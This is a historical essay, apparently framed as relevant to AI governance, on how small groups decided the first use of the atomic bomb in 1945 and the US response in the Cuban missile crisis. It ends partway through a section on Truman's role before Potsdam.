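# Small-circle decisions on the atomic bomb and in the Cuban missile crisis, and what they suggest about AI

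## The two episodes and what counts as a small circle

In the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, very few people made decisions that affected almost everyone else. In 1945 President Harry Truman, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and a few officials, officers and scientists decided how the United States would first use the atomic bomb. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy and about a dozen advisers chose the American response to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba.

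Historians have studied both cases for decades. People concerned with AI became interested in them more recently, because the first decisions about transformative AI (AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) may also fall to a few people. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) treats the making of the bomb as a reference case for transformative technologies, including AI. He also warns of large differences, for example that companies may do much of the work this time and that the world is not on the brink of total war.

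### From Roosevelt's death to Japan's surrender

Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945 and Truman, his vice-president, succeeded him. Truman inherited the war against Germany and Japan and the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb. On 25 April Stimson and General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, gave him his first full briefing on the project. Germany surrendered on 8 May. *The Terminal Conference*, by the US military's Joint Staff, explains that the Allies could then turn most of their planning to Japan.

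By then Groves's Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists, was choosing cities and working out methods of attack. The Interim Committee first met on 9 May. Stimson had set it up, with Truman's approval, to advise on atomic policy during and after the war. On 1 June its members recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). Stimson took the recommendation to Truman on 6 June. The four physicists on the committee's advisory Scientific Panel reported on 16 June that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war. The committee agreed with them on 21 June, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

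Meanwhile the generals were planning an invasion. At the White House on 18 June, Truman told them to go ahead with a landing on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, with a target date of 1 November. On 4 July the British government consented to the use of the bomb. The project's scientists exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert (the Trinity test) on 16 July, one day before the Allied leaders opened their conference at Potsdam, outside Berlin. A directive of 25 July ordered the air force to drop atomic bombs on listed Japanese cities as the bombs became ready. The next day the United States, Britain and China called on Japan to surrender, in a declaration that, as Ord points out, did not mention a new weapon.

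An American bomber dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. Another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, the day the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan. According to a cabinet member's diary, Truman told his cabinet on 10 August that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. The historian Alex Wellerstein quotes the diary entry in *The Most Awful Responsibility* and believes it. But on 14 August Truman was considering a third bomb, according to the British cable in the National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017). Japan's notice of surrender reached him a few hours later.

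To the people who dealt with it, an atomic bomb meant a single weapon, carried by a single aircraft, with the force of about 15,000 tons of high explosive. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) gives that yield for the Hiroshima type. Air forces could already destroy cities with conventional bombs. One raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed 90,000 people, according to Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, but it took a fleet of bombers.

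### From the first briefing to Khrushchev's announcement

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Analysts finished analyzing the photographs on 15 October, and Kennedy saw them the next morning. The photographs showed medium-range ballistic missiles, built to carry nuclear warheads. The historian David Coleman, in *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*, writes that the missiles, 90 miles off Florida, could reach much of the continental United States, and that American commanders could not guarantee they would destroy them all before the Soviets fired some.

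For the next week Kennedy and his advisers met in secret. They leaned at first towards a military strike. By 21 October Kennedy had settled on a naval blockade of weapons shipments, which his administration called a quarantine. He announced it on television at 7 p.m. on 22 October. The Organization of American States endorsed the quarantine on 23 October, and it took effect at 10 the next morning. The Defense Department's annual report, in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, describes the first encounters at sea. On 25 October the Navy let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* pass without boarding it. On 26 October sailors boarded and cleared the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-flagged freighter on Soviet charter.

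Saturday 27 October was the most dangerous day. During his advisers' morning meeting, Kennedy received a letter from the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, offering to remove the missiles if the United States withdrew its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*. The same day, a Soviet air-defence battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. On 28 October Khrushchev announced over Radio Moscow that he would dismantle the missiles and ship them home. In return, Kennedy promised that the United States would not invade Cuba and agreed, on condition of secrecy, to take the Jupiters out of Turkey. The quarantine lasted until 20 November, by which time the Navy had checked 55 merchant ships and found no prohibited cargo.

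### Five roles in a decision

In this report, a small circle is a group of about a dozen people or fewer whose agreement is enough to settle a decision that affects very many others. Attendance at meetings is a poor guide to whose agreement mattered. It helps to separate five roles: formally authorising a decision, setting its agenda, advising on it, being able to block it, and carrying it out. In both episodes, some people held several of these roles at once.

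Formal authority is the legal power to make a choice binding. In 1945 and in 1962 it lay with the president alone, though the two presidents used it very differently. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1987), Kennedy made every decision to board a ship himself. Historians disagree about how far Truman made a decision at all, as opposed to letting existing plans proceed.

Agenda-setting means determining which question decision-makers face and which options they see. Groves and the Target Committee did much of this in 1945. They sent up a list of cities on 10 May, with Kyoto and Hiroshima at the top, three weeks before the Interim Committee discussed what kind of target to hit. Some of the groundwork was laid before Truman became president, as the high command had picked the Pacific island of Tinian as the bombers' base in February. In 1962 Kennedy had publicly set part of the agenda himself.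 On 13 September he said that if the Soviet build-up in Cuba became offensive, the United States would do whatever it had to to protect its security. That arguably left his advisers little room a month later to ask whether to respond at all.

The Interim Committee, the Scientific Panel and Kennedy's group were all advisers who could recommend a decision but not compel one, whatever influence their members had. Groves later recalled that the Interim Committee's purpose was less to obtain advice than to assure Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. Groves is a self-serving witness, but his remark is a fair reason not to infer a committee's power from its title.

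The power to block is harder to identify, because people often hold it without any document that grants it. The clearest example is Stimson's refusal to allow the bombing of Kyoto, which both the Target Committee and Groves wanted as a target. He raised the matter again with Truman at Potsdam to make sure the city was spared. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* records that Nagasaki took Kyoto's place on the target list. One man's objection therefore moved the danger from one population to another, although Stimson supported using the bomb and objected only to the target.

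Britain, by contrast, could block on paper. Under an agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed at Quebec in August 1943, neither country would use the weapon against anyone else without the other's consent. A British field marshal, Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, gave that consent at the Pentagon on 4 July 1945, in front of nine other people. It occupies a few lines in Bundy and Makins (1945), *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, with no sign there of an argument. (Harvey Bundy, who kept the minutes with Roger Makins, was the father of McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser in 1962.)

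No foreign government had a comparable veto over the quarantine. Kennedy wanted the Organization of American States to endorse it, but he had announced it the evening before the vote, and a refusal probably would not have stopped him. Khrushchev could not prevent Kennedy from ordering a quarantine, but whether it ended in a settlement or a battle depended on his orders to his ships and missile crews.

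### Who they were and how many

The Interim Committee had eight members. Stimson was chairman, and his assistant George Harrison filled in when he was away. The others were Ralph Bard, under secretary of the navy; William Clayton, assistant secretary of state; the science administrators Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton; and James Byrnes, who was Truman's personal representative and soon became secretary of state. The four physicists of the Scientific Panel were J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, and Groves attended several meetings but were not members.

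Published versions of the record are not always reliable on these points. Stimson chaired the committee, but Teaching American History's introduction to the documents says that Groves and Oppenheimer did. Burr, describing the notes of the crucial meeting of 31 May, says Stimson presided, and the Department of Energy also names him as head, although it leaves Harrison off its list of members. The Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) has a heading dated 16 June above the minutes of 19 July, when Harrison was acting chairman and only four members were present. The mistake about the chairman matters more than most such errors because it implies that the men who built the bomb ran the inquiry into whether and how to use it. In fact, they spoke to a committee of civilians under a cabinet secretary, though it is reasonable to ask how much independence that secured.

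Kennedy's group is easier to list, since he listed it himself. In *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (1962) he established an Executive Committee of the National Security Council, soon known as the ExComm, with himself as chairman and twelve other regular members, whom he named by office. The holders were:

- Vice President Lyndon Johnson
- Secretary of State Dean Rusk and his under secretary, George Ball
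- Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric
- Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon
- Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother
- John McCone, director of central intelligence
- General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff
- Llewellyn Thompson, ambassador-at-large and a former ambassador in Moscow
- Theodore Sorensen, special counsel
- McGeorge Bundy, special assistant for national security

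Stephen Plotkin, an archivist at the Kennedy Library, lists the same people, except that he names Lyman Lemnitzer as the military member instead of Taylor. Taylor had replaced Lemnitzer at the start of that month.

The memorandum is dated 22 October, and Kennedy called the committee's first meeting for the following morning. By then he had chosen the quarantine. The group that debated it in the first week therefore had no formal status and met only at the president's invitation. This suited Kennedy, who in Plotkin's account preferred to take advice from particular people he thought had something to offer. The memorandum set no rule for voting, and attendance kept changing after it was issued. Another 59 people eventually had clearance to attend, including Donald Wilson of the United States Information Agency, who came because his chief was ill. "A dozen" is an approximate count of the regulars.

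| Role | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Missile crisis, 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Formally authorising | 1: Truman | 1: Kennedy |
| Setting the agenda | 2 principals: Stimson and Groves, with the Target Committee under Groves | 1 principal: Kennedy |
| Advising | 12: eight Interim Committee members and four panel scientists; Marshall and Groves also attended | 12 regular ExComm members; 59 others cleared over time |
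| Able to block | 2 Americans: Truman, and Stimson over targets; also the British government | 1: Kennedy |
| Carrying out | 125,310 employees at the Manhattan Project's peak; about 500,000 over the war | More than 100,000 in the Army's force; about 14,000 air reservists; eight aircraft carriers |

The rows for agenda-setting and blocking rest on judgement, and another reader might add Marshall or Byrnes to either. The table names fifteen Americans for 1945 and thirteen for 1962, counting each person once and leaving out the Target Committee and the workforces. The number whose agreement was needed was probably smaller in both cases. Any doubts Clayton had, for example, would very probably not have stopped the bombing.

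The numbers in the bottom row need some care. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took the peak figure, for June 1944, from the project's own personnel history. Turnover was very high. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, a fifth of the construction workforce left in an average month. Assuming a replacement rate of about 17% a month across the project, he estimated that about 485,000 people had worked on it up to August 1945, or about one American in 250. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a similar total of more than 500,000. At most a couple of thousand of them were at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

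These half a million people carried out the decision to build the bomb. They had done most of their work before the Interim Committee existed, and some did not know it was atomic work. Wellerstein reports that those who quit Hanford gave reasons such as illness, another job or poor working conditions, and he mentions none who objected to the weapon. A single specialised bomber unit, the 509th Composite Group, was given the mission to drop the bomb.

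In 1962 the people who carried out the decision were mostly servicemen, who moved into position and awaited orders while the president was still deciding. The Army's share of a possible invasion force numbered more than 100,000 men. The Marines put 5,000 troops into Guantanamo, the American base on Cuba, within 48 hours, and late on 27 October the Air Force received the order to call up its reservists. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had largely finished its work by the time anyone formally asked what to do with the bomb.

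### In what sense the stakes were civilization-scale

Here, a choice is civilization-scale if its possible outcomes include the ruin or lasting transformation of organised society well beyond the countries involved. The missile crisis qualifies directly, since a general nuclear war could have followed within days. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled most American nuclear weapons, went to DEFCON 2, the last stage of alert before war, and kept an eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air around the clock. Coleman dates the command's peak readiness to 4 November, a week after Khrushchev's announcement, when it had well over a thousand nuclear bombers and 182 ballistic missiles ready. The choices Kennedy and Khrushchev made carried a risk of catastrophe. Commentators at the time tried to estimate that risk, but there is still no agreed figure.

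The case is less obvious for 1945. The bomb killed about 70,000 people in Hiroshima at once and 140,000 by the end of the year, by Ord's figures, and about 60% as many in Nagasaki. These deaths were appalling, but the bombing of Japan was already killing people on this scale, and the American air force in the Pacific planned to eliminate every major Japanese city by 1 January 1946 with the weapons it had. If these deaths were all that mattered about the decision, it would belong with the other major bombing decisions of the war.

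The larger stake was the precedent of using such a weapon, and the arms race that followed. Officials foresaw the arms race before the bomb was used. Bush and Conant warned Stimson of a global arms race in September 1944. In his memorandum for Truman on 25 April 1945, Stimson wrote that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed" if the weapon went unchecked after the war, and he told the president that the American monopoly could not last. No one in the circle supposed that there would be only one or two bombs. At Potsdam, Stimson showed Truman a telegram with a forecast of possibly three more in September and seven or more in December. The Soviet Union had its own fission bomb by 1949, Britain by 1952, France by 1960 and China by 1964. The United States tested a far more powerful fusion bomb in 1952, the Soviet Union followed within a few years, and the missiles in Cuba were a product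 of this race.

How much of this resulted from the decision of 1945 is a separate question. The Soviet programme had restarted in 1943, with the help of spies, and was unlikely to have stopped if the Americans had held a demonstration instead. But Stalin's government expanded it immediately after Hiroshima, which proved to everyone that such a bomb would work. Before the bombing, the scientists disagreed about what effect the precedent would have. Most of those who worried about it thought that using the bomb in war would make later use more likely, but the physicist Edward Teller argued in July 1945 that seeing its effects might help to keep the peace. Ord presumes that both effects were real but does not know which was stronger.

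## What the Interim Committee decided and what it took for granted

The Interim Committee met eight times between 9 May and 19 July 1945, according to the list of its notes in the Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb*. Its members talked for hours about how to use the bomb and what to do with atomic energy after the war, but they hardly discussed whether to use the bomb. Nobody had forbidden the question, but it was never on their agenda because other people had already assumed the answer. Whoever sets the agenda can often decide a good deal without winning an argument, because a committee asked what kind of target would be best will recommend a kind of target.

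### Before the first meeting

Roosevelt began narrowing the circle in the autumn of 1941, when he assigned atomic policy to five men: Vice President Henry Wallace, Stimson, Marshall, Bush and Conant. Stimson, in *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson*, called them the general policy group. Bush and Conant had scientific training but ran research for the government, and the group included none of the physicists then working on uranium. In June 1942 the group recommended greatly expanding the work and transferring most of it to the War Department. Roosevelt approved, and the group appointed a military policy committee, chaired by Bush, to keep the weapon's military side under review.

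In May 1943 that committee discussed possible targets for a first bomb. Its members favoured a military target, and Japan over Germany. The idea of hitting a city seems to have come later, and more from Los Alamos than from Washington. Engineers there had looked into an underwater bomb for attacking ships, then concentrated on one that would explode in the air. The practical problems of delivering such a weapon and making it work led them towards large built-up areas, so a grave moral choice may have been largely a by-product of engineering.

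Bush and Conant did think further ahead. Their September 1944 memorandum to Stimson warned of an arms race, and it also discussed the limits of secrecy and the far more powerful hydrogen bombs that might follow. They wanted countries to exchange information and accept international inspection. Burr reports the view of the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg that Roosevelt's belief in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly alarmed the two men. Most of their worries were about the period after the war, as was much of the Interim Committee's work the following year.

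Groves had a plan for using the bomb in the war about two weeks before the Interim Committee first met. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, he wrote on 23 April 1945 that the first gun-type (uranium) bomb should be ready about 1 August, and that he did not think it needed a full-scale test. He added that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

The committee's official task did not include deciding whether to use the bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, its members were to study "temporary war controls and later publicity"; a timeline from Stanford University adds post-war research, development, controls and legislation. The Department of Energy instead says the committee was to recommend the proper use of atomic weapons in wartime and a policy for the peace. That is closer to what the members ended up doing,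 but it overstates their official task. Members assigned to study controls and publicity could reasonably assume that someone else had dealt with whether to drop the bomb.

### Choosing a kind of target

Groves's Target Committee began work first. On 27 April its officers and scientists discussed bombing technique and the cities still available. One was Hiroshima, the largest untouched target not on the priority list of the bomber command attacking Japan. The committee met again on 10 and 11 May in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos, with a dozen people present on the first morning. Oppenheimer presented an agenda of eleven items, from the height of detonation to rehearsals.

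The summary that the Target Committee (1945) sent to Groves gives a frank account of how its members picked cities. Dr Stearns, a member, had looked for important targets in urban areas more than three miles across that blast could damage effectively. They also had to be unlikely to come under attack before August, presumably because an atomic bomb on a burnt-out city would have shown very little. Stearns had five places that the air force was willing to reserve for the purpose: Kyoto, Hiroshima, Yokohama, the arsenal at Kokura, and Niigata. The committee recommended the first four.

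The members discussed psychology as a separate item. They wanted the greatest possible effect on Japan and a first use spectacular enough for the rest of the world to recognise the weapon's importance. Hiroshima was a good size, and the nearby hills might focus the blast, so one bomb could destroy a large part of the city. They considered following up with a fire raid, since the bomb would probably have paralysed the firefighters, but preferred to wait until the next day, partly so that photographs would show the damage from the bomb alone.

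Under a heading that puts "military" in quotation marks, they agreed that any small, strictly military objective should lie inside a much larger area that blast could damage, so that the bomb wouldn't be wasted if the crew missed. They were also very unsure how big the explosion would be, and planned fuses for the plutonium bomb for yields of 700, 2,000 or 5,000 tons. A large city was the safe choice for a weapon that might miss and might underperform. The Trinity test removed much of the doubt about yield. In a report that Wellerstein reproduces, Groves estimated the test's yield at more than 15,000 to 20,000 tons. As far as the notes show, nobody asked whether a more isolated target would now do when the Interim Committee met three days after the test.

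The Target Committee also discussed bombing the emperor's palace in Tokyo. Its members declined to recommend this and left the decision to "authorities on military policy". So they could recognise a political choice, but they treated the ranking of cities as a technical matter. After a third meeting, at the Pentagon on 28 May, the list was Kokura, Hiroshima, Niigata and Kyoto.

Three days later, on 31 May, the Interim Committee met for five and a quarter hours. The bomb's effect on Japan was one of six topics Burr lists, along with the stages of the project, secrecy, the Soviet Union, cooperation with friendly powers, and what to do about "undesirable scientists". The members wanted the greatest psychological effect, and agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with a large workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses".

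The plant gave the attack a military purpose, and the houses added much of the shock, since children and others with no part in war production lived in them. Burr reports that the historian Barton Bernstein reads the wording as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing. The wording also made agreement easier, because members who disliked killing civilians could think of the factory, and those who wanted to frighten Tokyo into surrender could think of the streets around it. It made no difference to the residents, because a bomb meant for an urban area three miles across would wreck their houses whatever the crew aimed at. The Target Committee had adopted nearly the same rule three weeks earlier because it feared the bomb would miss, and civilians led by a cabinet secretary had now approved it.

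### The demonstration

An alternative did come up over lunch on 31 May, when Lawrence suggested that a demonstration of the bomb might convince the Japanese to surrender. The others talked it over and rejected it, according to the Atomic Archive. The break between the two sessions lasted an hour, and the discussion was probably much shorter. Participants later gave differing accounts of it.

Those present objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might move American prisoners of war into the area, that they might shoot down the plane, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. The risks to the prisoners and the plane are good reasons not to announce the time and place of an explosion over Japan, but they don't apply to an explosion on an empty island with foreign observers. The fear of a dud was reasonable in May and less so after the Trinity test, although the uranium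 bomb dropped on Hiroshima used a different, untested design.

The loss of shock is the only objection that applies to every kind of demonstration, and it depends on a guess about how Japan's leaders would react. The committee had no specialist on Japan. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador in Tokyo, was not a member. Grew was pressing a different alternative, and on 13 June he wrote to Truman that the war would last longer and many more people would die if the United States did not make clear what it intended for the emperor. The historian Herbert Bix thinks Japan's leaders would probably not have surrendered even with that assurance.

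The Scientific Panel gave the demonstration a second hearing. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) answered a request for comments on the "initial use" of the weapon, a request that presupposed it would be used. The panel's four physicists told Stimson that their fellow scientists were divided. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would hurt the American position in later negotiations. Others cared more about preventing war than about eliminating this one weapon, and thought that immediate military use would save American lives and improve international prospects. The four physicists felt closer to the second group. They could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

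The second of those statements does not follow from the first. Compton and his colleagues rejected a demonstration because it was unlikely to end the war by itself, but nobody applied that test to the bombing of a city. Two days after they reported, Truman told his generals to go ahead with the landing on Kyushu. The scarcity of bombs was a better argument for their conclusion, though they did not use it. In late July, Stimson's office expected one plutonium bomb about 6 August and no second until about 24 August. The only other bomb was a single uranium one, so a failed demonstration would have used up a large part of the supply.

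Compton and colleagues closed by disclaiming any "special competence" in political, social and military problems, which is odd because their judgement was largely political. Oppenheimer signed for the panel. Five weeks earlier he had presented the agenda at the meeting that ranked the cities, so one of the scientists checking the plan had helped to make it.

On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed with the panel. It reaffirmed that the bomb should be used at the earliest opportunity, without warning, and on the kind of target it had already described. It also recommended revoking the clause that required British consent.

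### What to tell Stalin

The committee changed its mind about how much to tell the Soviet Union. At the 31 May meeting Marshall suggested inviting two Russian scientists to watch the test. Byrnes objected that if the Russians learned anything, even in general terms, Stalin would ask to become a partner. Most of those present wanted to protect the secrets for the time being, though they conceded that the American monopoly could not last. The next day they met executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, and came away more confident that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in production plants; the Soviet Union had its own bomb four years later.

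When Stimson saw Truman on 6 June, they agreed that the president would stall if the Soviets asked about atomic weapons at Potsdam. According to Burr, any later partnership would depend on settling the Polish, Romanian, Yugoslav and Manchurian problems.

Then the Scientific Panel recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the work before using the bomb, and inviting their suggestions for cooperation. On 21 June the committee agreed that Truman should tell Stalin at Potsdam that the Americans had a new type of weapon and intended to use it on the Japanese, but it left out the invitation. In three weeks its members had moved from secrecy until after the attack to limited disclosure before it. They could reconsider a decision, at least when their own scientific advisers recommended a change, but the panel did not recommend against using the bomb.

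Byrnes was one of eight members, but he probably had more than an equal say because he represented Truman. Much of the evidence about his motives comes from long afterwards. In 1965, according to NZPA-Reuter's *War-time Ally Mistrusted*, he said on television that it had been "ever present in my mind" to finish the Pacific war before the Russians came in. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, later recalled proposing that the United States let Japan keep its emperor and, if that failed, reveal the bomb. In McCloy's telling, Truman was interested, but Byrnes quashed the idea because he opposed any deal with Japan. Burr also cites Forrest Pogue's account, in which McCloy opened the subject by asking "Why not use the bomb?" The two versions are hard to reconcile, and there is no known record of the part of the 18 June meeting that dealt with the bomb.

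Stimson, like Byrnes, was thinking about leverage. On 14 May he told McCloy that the United States held a "royal straight flush" in dealing with Moscow. Historians still disagree about whether the hope of leverage shaped the decision to use the bomb or was only a bonus. Either way, it gave the members one more reason not to look hard for alternatives.

### The objections and how far they travelled

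Marshall was the most senior doubter. On 29 May, two days before the main meeting, he discussed the bomb with Stimson and McCloy. He suggested that the first one might be used on a plainly military target, such as a large naval installation, and that people in any manufacturing areas targeted afterwards should be warned to leave. He worried about the "opprobrium" that might follow ill-considered use. Stimson, who chaired the Interim Committee, therefore knew that the head of the army had misgivings about the targets, and McCloy's note of the conversation went into his confidential files. But Marshall attended the committee's meeting on 31 May as a guest and was absent in the afternoon. The historian Robert Newman, a strong defender of the bombings, has conceded that the outcome might well have been different if Marshall had been there.

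According to Burr, Bernstein thinks Marshall and Stimson were caught between an older morality that ruled out deliberately killing noncombatants and a newer one of nearly total war. Stimson's behaviour fits this description. When he brought Truman the committee's recommendation on 6 June, he also shared his doubts about bombing cities and killing civilians.

The next objection came from Chicago, where the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory had done much of the early work on plutonium. On 2 June Arthur Compton, its director, briefed the staff on the Interim Committee's findings. According to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, he was convinced that scientists should have a large part in the decision, and his briefing prompted a burst of activity. A committee led by the physicist James Franck, which included the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote a report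 opposing a surprise attack on Japan.

Franck and his colleagues expected a nuclear arms race to start in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration that nuclear weapons existed, and thought only international control could stop it. Control would require trust, and a country that had used the bomb without warning would find trust hard to get. They therefore proposed showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. A critic could answer that, by their own reasoning, a demonstration would start the race too. Their case for it therefore depended on whether other governments would trust a United States that had held back from a surprise attack, and nobody could know that in June 1945. Sherwin notes that Franck's group and Truman's circle both assumed an attack on Japan would shock the Russians, though they drew opposite conclusions from it.

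Compton sent Stimson the Franck Report on 12 June with a covering memorandum in which he raised doubts about its recommendations but urged him to study it. Four days later Compton signed the Scientific Panel's report, which came to the opposite conclusion. Stimson's assistant, Harrison, summarised Franck's arguments for him on 26 June, five days after the Interim Committee had reaffirmed its recommendation. The report thus reached Stimson's office in time, but it is unclear whether he read it himself before the matter closed, and there is no sign that it reached Truman.

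Two days later Harrison passed on another objection, from Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the committee. Bard had gone along with the recommendation of 1 June, but in a memorandum of 27 June he asked for a preliminary warning to Japan, so that the United States could keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation". He was asking for much less than Franck, since the United States could give a warning and still bomb a city afterwards. Historians disagree about whether Bard put his case to Truman. Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that he did, and that Truman told him he had already examined the question of a warning thoroughly. Bernstein points out that Bard later denied meeting Truman about it, and that the White House appointment logs support his denial. On that evidence, his memorandum probably went no further than Stimson.

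Szilard had already tried to reach the president. On 25 May, according to the Stanford University timeline, he went to the White House with a letter of introduction from Albert Einstein, but Truman's appointments secretary sent him on to Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Szilard was outspoken and had no part in the operational work on the bomb, and Groves kept him under surveillance. He tried again with a petition. In the first version, dated 3 July, he asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs altogether in that phase of the war (Szilard, 1945, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*). Fifty-nine people at the Chicago laboratory signed it, but he never submitted it and rewrote it to win broader support.

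*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) had 70 signatures, including Szilard's own, by 17 July. The signers now conceded that atomic attacks might be an effective method of warfare. They wrote that they had worked on the bomb because they feared an enemy would use one on the United States, and that Germany's defeat had ended that danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published their terms in detail and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities, above all the danger that the first country to use the weapon would open the way to "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

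Rewriting the petition made it easier to sign and to satisfy. Nine days later the Allies published terms at Potsdam, and Japan did not accept them. Truman could have said that he had met the first request, though this was open to dispute because the declaration did not settle the emperor's future.

Accounts of what happened to the petition differ, but it did enter the War Department's records on the bomb. The Truman Library's copy comes from the records of the army's engineers, not the president's own papers, and was in a file called "S-1 Interim Committee - Scientific Panel" (S-1 was a code name for the bomb). Gene Dannen, who has published the text with its signers, places it in folder 76 of the Harrison-Bundy files, named after Stimson's two assistants. According to Burr's references, the Franck Report and the Scientific Panel's reply are in the same folder. It isn't clear from the filing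 when the petition arrived. Truman, the man it was meant for, was in Germany on the day Szilard dated it, and the strike order followed eight days later. Nothing in these files suggests that he saw it before Hiroshima.

The file also holds two undated lists, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, on which officials sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. Dannen concludes that the lists were used to retaliate against the signers. That is plausible, but the lists themselves do not show how they were used.

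### Why nobody reopened the question

The members of the Interim Committee could have told their critics that there was no question to reopen. The country was at war, it had built the bomb for that war, and its air force was already burning cities. Governments do not usually appoint a committee to decide whether to use a new weapon against an enemy they are fighting. Bernstein argues that Truman and his advisers considered the bomb a legitimate weapon and so saw no reason to explore alternatives. On this view, there was no debate because nothing had happened to upset an assumption that was several years old, not because anyone had manipulated the agenda.

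The scientists who signed Szilard's petition thought Germany's defeat had changed the case for using the bomb. But Groves had written in April that the target was always expected to be Japan, and the military policy committee had been leaning toward Japan since 1943. Germany's surrender took away the scientists' reason for building the bomb but left the officials' plan intact, which helps explain why the petition's argument made so little impression in Washington.

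A more serious problem for the members' defence is that they did not think of the bomb as an ordinary weapon. Stimson had warned Truman in April that it might destroy civilization. Bush and Conant had written about inspection and hydrogen bombs, and the committee existed because atomic energy seemed to need a policy of its own. Its members planned for the postwar years as if the bomb were something new in history, yet treated it as one more munition in the summer of 1945. They may have been right to use it, but by their own account of what it was, its first use deserved more discussion than an hour at lunch and a page from four physicists.

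The committee's last recorded meeting before Hiroshima shows how settled the matter was. On 19 July, three days after Trinity, Harrison read out the cables about the test, and the members agreed to send Oppenheimer a letter of congratulations. They postponed Bush and Conant's proposal for international control through the United Nations until after the Potsdam Conference. They mostly discussed a draft bill for a peacetime atomic commission, down to the salaries of its administrator ($15,000) and deputy ($12,000).

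If the committee never decided whether to use the bomb, either someone else did or no one did. Malloy (2023), in *Four Days in May*, lists the date of Truman's decision among the controversies over the bombings. The closest thing he finds to a presidential directive is the strike order, which a general signed and Stimson approved.

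## How much of the decision was Truman's

Truman always said that he had decided to use the bomb. In a speech he drafted in December 1945 for the Gridiron Club, a society of Washington journalists, he called it the most terrible decision a man ever had to make. He wrote that he had made it at Potsdam, after he and Stimson had weighed it prayerfully. Groves, who did much of the operational planning, recalled Truman's role as "one of noninterference—basically, a decision not to upset the existing plans". Wellerstein quotes the remark in *What You May Not Know About Truman* and largely agrees with it.

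The two men meant different things by "decision". To choose, a person has to know of at least two courses of action and pick one. To approve, he only has to say yes to a course that someone else puts to him. Not interfering takes less still, since the plan goes ahead unless he stops it. Truman had the authority to stop the bombing, so he was formally responsible for it whichever of these he did. But if he merely let it happen, then thinking about the alternatives was somebody else's job, or nobody's. (Whether Japan would have surrendered without the bomb is a separate dispute.)

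### Before Potsdam

Truman had been president for 13 days when Stimson and Groves briefed him on 25 April. They had been in no hurry because they knew the important choices had already been made, according to the historian David Kennedy in *Why U.S. Leaders Never Questioned the Idea of Dropping the Bomb*. Groves, who came in by a back door to avoid the press, brought a 23-page report that covered everything from raw materials to the plan of attack. Stimson brought a three-page memorandum on the larger problems. The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves recalled more than a decade later that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers, and that Stimson replied that they could not put it more concisely. Wellerstein finds it hard to imagine anyone absorbing so much in that time. There is no sign that Truman questioned the plan to use the bomb on Japan.

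In the report, Groves expected a second uranium bomb before the end of the year and others about every sixty days. According to Burr, he also expected a plutonium weapon in August, when the first uranium bomb was due. A careful reader would have known in April that two bombs of different types might be ready in the same month, but Truman may not have read the report carefully.

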